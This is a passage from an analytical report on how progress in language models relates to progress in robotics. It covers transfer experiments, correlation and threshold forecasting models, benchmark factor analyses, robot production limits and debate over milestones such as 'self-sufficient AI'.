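| Left to right | 53.7% | 61.3% | 69.3% |

The model improved at what it practised but not at SAT. Three more versions, trained by reinforcement learning, didn't beat the original on SAT either. Judging by the scores, the test probably has about 150 questions, so the drops of 1 or 2 points amount to only two or three answers. Five of the six versions also did worse on multiple-choice questions about robot failures, so the practice didn't reliably transfer even within robotics.

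Anupam and colleagues also compared Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with GPT-5 on their robot images. With three items to order and a high reasoning limit, GPT-5 was better at ordering frames, 47% to 38%. The two models were within about 3 points on distance and left-to-right order. Training a model for embodied reasoning didn't give it a clear lead over a general-purpose model, even on pictures of robots, although other differences between the models could have hidden a benefit.

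Training on spatial questions can transfer more widely. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model improved on five external spatial tests after training on questions that combine several spatial relations. Robot policies built on the trained model also improved, whereas most of the extra training in *VLM4VLA* did not improve the policies built after it. But because the *MultihopSpatial* training involved answering questions, the result isn't evidence that controlling a robot helps.

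### Why robots get more than they give

Hernandez and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason for the imbalance. Data from elsewhere helps most when a model has little data for its own task, and robots have little while language models can learn from trillions of words. Robot data may still help with knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how a cloth folds or how hard to grip a cup. Any benefit should therefore appear first on spatial and physical questions, and a test of essay writing or algebra would probably miss it.

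Robot recordings also cover a narrow range of tasks and settings. In the Robo2VLM dataset, picking, putting and moving make up 52% of the tasks, and 76% of the scenes are in offices, laboratories and kitchens. Two of the 13 source datasets supply more than four-fifths of the questions. A model trained on these recordings would learn mostly about small objects on tables.

Ordinary video covers far more of the world than robot data does, and models may learn many of the same things from it. Anupam and colleagues' questions about distance and left-to-right order need only a photograph, because other vision models produced the answers. Their frame-ordering questions need only a video and a description of the task. Ordinary video, such as recordings of people cooking, could therefore have produced the same gain from any of these questions.

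Robot recordings add the exact command, the force and the result to video. This information could teach a model things about cause and effect that it can't learn by watching. Dong and colleagues' finding that models trained on video predict hands much better than the objects they handle is consistent with such a benefit. An experiment could test this by training two models to predict what happens next, one on complete robot recordings and the other on the same recordings without the commands and forces. If the first model did better on physical questions that don't involve a robot, that would give the embodiment hypothesis real support.

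Vedder claims that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on teleoperation data. Even if OpenAI confirmed this, it wouldn't show how the data affected the model's general abilities. Google disclosed the robot data used to train PaLM-E, and the effect of that data on PaLM-E's general abilities is still unknown.

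## What progress in one field tells a forecaster about the other

Suppose language models improve much faster next year than forecasters expected. How much they should then raise their robotics forecasts depends on how strongly forecast errors in the two fields are correlated.

### The shared-factor model

The simplest model splits the surprise in each field into a factor common to both, G, and a part of its own:

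L = √r × G + √(1 − r) × U

R = √r × G + √(1 − r) × V

L is the surprise in language models and R the surprise in robotics. U and V are the parts that each affect only one field, such as a new supply of robot demonstrations. G, U and V are independent, and every quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between L and R is then r.

If all these quantities follow a normal distribution and language models do one standard deviation better than expected, the forecaster should expect robots to do r standard deviations better. The uncertainty about robots also shrinks, but a share of 1 − r² of the original variance remains:

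| Correlation r | Expected surprise in robotics | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Chance that robots beat the old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 91% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 36% | 0.60 | 91% |

In an invented example, a forecaster expects robots' success rate on a benchmark to rise by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5. Language models then improve by one standard deviation more than expected. If the correlation between progress in the two fields is 0.3, the robot forecast rises to 11.5 points with a standard deviation of 4.8. If the correlation is 0.8, it rises to 14 points with a standard deviation of 3. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore hardly worth acting on, and even with 0.8, robots' progress could still easily fall short of the forecast.

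This correlation is different from the correlation between two rising trends. Coding scores and the number of humanoids built each year are strongly correlated because both have risen quickly, but that doesn't mean an unusually good year for coding brings an unusually good year for humanoid production.

### The threshold model

The shared-factor model assumes that r stays the same. In a threshold model, general ability makes almost no difference to robots until it passes some level T:

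R = V + b × max(0, G − T)

Here R is how well the best robots perform, G is the general ability of the best language models, b is how much each point of G above the threshold T adds to R, and V covers everything else. If T is 60 and b is 2 (invented numbers), raising G from 40 to 55 doesn't change R, but raising it from 55 to 65 adds 10 points to R.

Even if language models improve smoothly, they may not raise the best robotics results until they pass a threshold, because engineers can use whichever system works best. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time and the best dedicated policy succeeded 19.3% of the time, so a language model could have succeeded twenty times as often as GPT-5.5 without raising the best score. A forecaster who looked only at the best score would have concluded that language models didn't matter.

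Years of weak correlation are a good reason to expect weak correlation next year if the shared-factor model is right, but if the threshold model is right, they may only mean that language models haven't reached the threshold yet.

### A forecast from August 2026

In August 2026, ameliakmichael described robotics as "only weakly coupled" to frontier models and observed that new frontier models didn't usually lead directly to better robot models. But ameliakmichael added that once frontier models passed some level of ability, they might quickly improve robotics by controlling robots themselves or by transforming how companies train robot policies. This could bypass the slow collection of robot data, so forecasts based on robotics scaling laws might be too low.

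OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and within weeks it ranked above every dedicated policy on RoboDojo. ameliakmichael had thought language models were a long way from operating complex robots such as humanoids. But by late November, every model Artificial Analysis tested could walk a humanoid to its goal, although only in simulation and after practice.

The outcome supports the warning about a threshold, and the weak coupling seen in the past poorly predicted the following months. The narrower claim about robot models has held up better. Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still improving at roughly their pace of the past two years, while language models account for most of the recent jump. That fits the weak correlations between small backbones and the policies built on them. Direct control improved a lot without an obvious effect on the other channels.

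However, the change may have been less sudden than a threshold suggests. When language models supervised a trained robot policy in Anthropic's July tests, earlier models destroyed most of the policy's value, while the best recent ones preserved most of it. The September release was also a fairly small step on Playground's index. GPT-6 Astra and three later leaders, two of them not language models, all had about 20 to 1 odds of beating π0. Then, within eight days in November, the leader's odds rose to 50 to 1 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 104 to 1 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

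One case can't settle which model is right, but it can change their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gave the threshold model a 25% chance in August and constant weak coupling 75%. Suppose also that a jump like Astra's within three months had a 15% chance under the threshold model and a 2% chance under weak coupling (all invented numbers). After the jump, the threshold model's probability is

(0.25 × 0.15) / (0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.02) ≈ 71%

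This is a large update, but it leaves out a rival explanation. If OpenAI trained Astra on robot data, a jump would be likely even without a threshold in general ability. The forecast also gave no date, probability or level for the threshold, so it would have been hard to prove wrong if nothing had happened. Even if Astra passed a threshold, tasks involving delicate contact may have a separate threshold that no model has reached.

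### What benchmark scores have in common

Estimating r requires measurements, and most of the available ones cover only language models. Researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why some models do well on many tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the two extremes. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. In the other, a single general ability g explains everything that the scores have in common:

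score = λ × g + error

The loading λ indicates how strongly a benchmark depends on g. If scores and g are standardised and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

The evidence suggests that language models' benchmark scores mostly reflect a single ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's loading on that factor was above 0.76, so the one-factor model implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, although the data supported up to three factors.

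But the number of factors depends on the models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate abilities for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated only 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, yet a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge correlated at 0.04. If two written tests can be almost unrelated, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a robot test shares the general factor.

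Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlations. Models may have a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or AI companies may improve every area separately for each release, for example by buying training data for each one. If the second explanation is right, the correlations hold only among the areas that companies are working on. Robotics could have been uncorrelated with everything else for years and then become correlated as soon as OpenAI and Anthropic started to train for it. To an outsider, that would look as if general ability had crossed a threshold.

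The most direct measurement comes from Playground, which compared coding scores with robot ratings for 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The correlation also applies only to language models that control robots, mostly by writing code, and not to robotics as a whole, which includes policies that contain only a small language model or none.

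The newest leading models rated higher than their coding scores would predict. Playground fitted a trend between coding scores and ratings for the 13 models released before October, then used it to predict the ratings of later models. GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded its predicted rating by 382 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 by 190. On this scale, 400 points means ten times the odds of winning a comparison, so the two models had about nine and three times the predicted odds. Also accounting for general intelligence scores barely reduced the gaps, to 362 and 186 points.

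Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but it accepts that its data can't establish the cause. A threshold would also put the strongest models above a trend fitted to weaker ones. The comparison with Google's models makes a threshold in coding ability look less likely:

| Upgrade | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 |
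| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 |

Gemini 4 Carbon codes nearly as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its robot rating stayed close to the old trend. Either the threshold lies in the narrow gap between their coding abilities, or OpenAI did something that helps with robots in particular. The second explanation seems more likely, although two upgrades are very little evidence.

Rankings provide similar evidence, from even smaller samples. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a general index that tests knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, but includes no robot tasks. In the September version, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 53 points, six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap did little to predict how much better Astra would be than Sol at controlling robots.

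In October, GPT-6 Astra ranked second of four language models on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test, scoring 75.99% to Claude Opus 5.5's 76.28%, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Opus 5.5 led on spatial understanding and manipulation, while Astra led on following instructions. Two unrelated rankings of four models will match exactly one time in 24, and two of three models one time in six. Even a perfect match between a general index and a robot test would therefore be weak evidence of a link between them.

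Robot tests also give conflicting results. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top two places on Playground's index, but both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test built from ten real work settings, such as making milk tea and coffee (Sina, *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」*, 2026).

### Growth rates in different fields

The evaluation group METR compares fields by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated these horizons from published benchmark scores. The figures are from 2025 and are far out of date as levels, but they show how much growth rates can differ:

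| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

A forecaster needs to know how fast robots are improving as well as how far behind they are. For example, if computer use is 50 times behind and doubles every four months, it reaches the other fields' current level after 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. At the self-driving pace, covering the same 50-fold gap would take more than nine years.

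Self-driving is the closest of these fields to robotics, and its time horizon grew much more slowly than those of the others, which is some evidence against a high r. But METR measured Tesla's software from drivers' reports of how far it went between interventions, and notes that Waymo was probably far ahead. The main results leave out robot manipulation. RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, appears only in the appendix, where METR uses the length of each demonstration to estimate the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

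### "Robots lag, so general AI is far off"

Moravec's paradox is the main reason to doubt the common argument that an AI must be far from general intelligence if it can't load a dishwasher. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play a good game of draughts than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that this was because evolution had refined movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Movement feels easy to people only because they do the difficult part unconsciously.

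Physical Intelligence argues that people can't explain how they hold a pencil or wipe with a sponge in enough detail for an engineer to program a robot to do it. Language models learn from what people have written, so they miss much of this knowledge too.

If Moravec was right, robots should lag whether general AI is near or far. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that robots would lag in 90% of cases where general AI is ten years away and 95% of cases where it is thirty years away. Seeing them lag would then multiply the odds of the later date by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

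An AI that could quickly build realistic simulations and invent better training methods should improve robots soon after it appears. If robots don't improve, such an AI probably isn't working on them yet, but robotics' lag behind language models is weak evidence about when one will arrive.

A lag can also close faster than experts expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using vision and more demonstrations. The robots were still far from reliable. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts their average success rate on these challenges at around 52%.

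### "Language models advance, so physical work will soon be automated"

The opposite mistake is to assume that robots will soon follow wherever language models lead. Rivière and Denain surveyed robots for Epoch AI in February 2026 and graded how close they were to useful work on 14 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Delivering food; transporting a person through a building |
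| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

The pattern depends more on the setting than on how much intelligence a task seems to need. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room without failing, but not when reaching for a glass. Engineers can also arrange a warehouse to suit the robot. One company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months, but towels are uniform, unlike a family's clothes. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and say people shouldn't assume that a robot can do this unless a demonstration shows it.

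The survey predates Astra, so some of its grades may be too low by now. But a new language model hasn't removed the physical difficulties. Figure's robot could already load a dishwasher with real dishes in February, while language models controlling a simulated humanoid in November almost always failed to load one. Wallstreetcn reports that on RoboColiseum, all four language models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space but lost to one dedicated policy, Paimon, at manipulation.

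On a leading benchmark with real robots, Playground reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115. If progress continued for another year at its pace since September, the best system would complete about nine in ten, at roughly $12 each. At the pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. A forecaster can't tell from three months of data which pace to expect.

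However good robot software becomes, its use is limited by the number of robots available to run it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The tightest limit on parts is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so existing supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. New factories take at least 6 to 9 months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

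They also consider what would happen if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. By the end of 2030, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These numbers are small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If 10 million robots each worked 20 hours a day, but five times more slowly than a person, they would do the work of

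10 million × (20 / 8) / 5 = 5 million

people on eight-hour days. Robots as fast as people would replace 25 million workers, which is still a small share of the total.

The production limit matters less for machines that already exist. Manufacturers built about 570,000 robot arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, in 2025. If language models controlled such machines over the internet, as Isola proposes, automation wouldn't have to wait for new factories. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots, which could eventually speed up production a great deal. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect fast automation in places that already have suitable machines, and much slower automation of work that needs new ones.

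### "Robot scores rose, so general ability rose"

In the shared-factor model, r applies equally in both directions, so a surprise in robotics should also change expectations about language models. In practice, this inference is rarely useful because researchers can test a language model's reasoning and coding directly and cheaply. Once a forecaster knows those results, a robot score adds little information about general ability.

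Robot scores can also rise without any gain in general ability. A dedicated policy improves when its developer collects more demonstrations. A language model may have had training specifically for robots, as Playground suspects of the newest leaders. Scores also depend on the harness. On RoboColiseum, when researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes, according to Wallstreetcn.

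The inference is stronger when these explanations don't apply. If models from several companies improved together on a new robot test, with the same harness and no sign of robot training, the natural explanation would be a rise in general spatial ability. Better scores on unrelated spatial tasks, such as designing 3D parts, would support that explanation. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is the opposite of this pattern.

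### Milestones with and without physical work

Two forecasters can agree about every technology and still give dates decades apart because they define advanced AI differently. METR's time horizon covers work on a computer, so it would not be affected if robots stopped improving. Another common milestone is an AI that can do AI research, which Epoch AI lists as a question for benchmarks. That research also takes place mostly on computers, although it needs chips and data centres, which have to be built.

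Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a milestone at the other extreme, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and expand their population if every human died. They would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair the machines in them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says this will more likely than not happen within 10 years, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

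A milestone such as self-sufficiency needs success in both fields, so news about one has a limited effect on its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of mastering the intellectual work by some date and robots a 20% chance of mastering the physical work. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 12%. If robots can succeed only when the intellectual work is also solved, the chance of both is 20%. Learning that AI has mastered the intellectual work raises the chance of both to 20% in the first case and 33% in the second. Even with the strongest possible dependence on language models, self-sufficiency would remain unlikely by that date.

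Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra leans towards blaming the software, and thinks today's humanoids could do much more with better "brains". In that case, progress in general AI should carry over strongly to robotics, and r is high. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. Robot hands lack the touch sensors and precision of human ones, and a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week. Better language models would then help much less, unless they also helped engineers design better hardware.

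Lee expects that once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, it will take 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Denain and Rivière's estimates make the lower end of that range plausible. If factories reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2034 and a billion in 2037, seven to ten years after the surge in demand began. Sustaining that doubling for so long would be very difficult, and the calculation assumes that the robots last.

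Cotra's forecast depends only partly on humanoids. She thinks a superintelligent AI might direct lab work leading to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which would make today's production figures irrelevant. She also expects AI companies to train models on the practical knowledge of chip-factory workers, because automating that work would be very profitable. Lee doubts that such knowledge is easy to capture. He points out that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the semiconductor industry if all its employees disappeared, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

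Weaker milestones fall between these extremes. In one, an AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces and do the physical work. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at every mine and telephone pole. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and would like researchers to track that number as it falls. The number would measure progress in both fields, since better planning reduces the number of experts needed and better robots reduce the number of manual workers.
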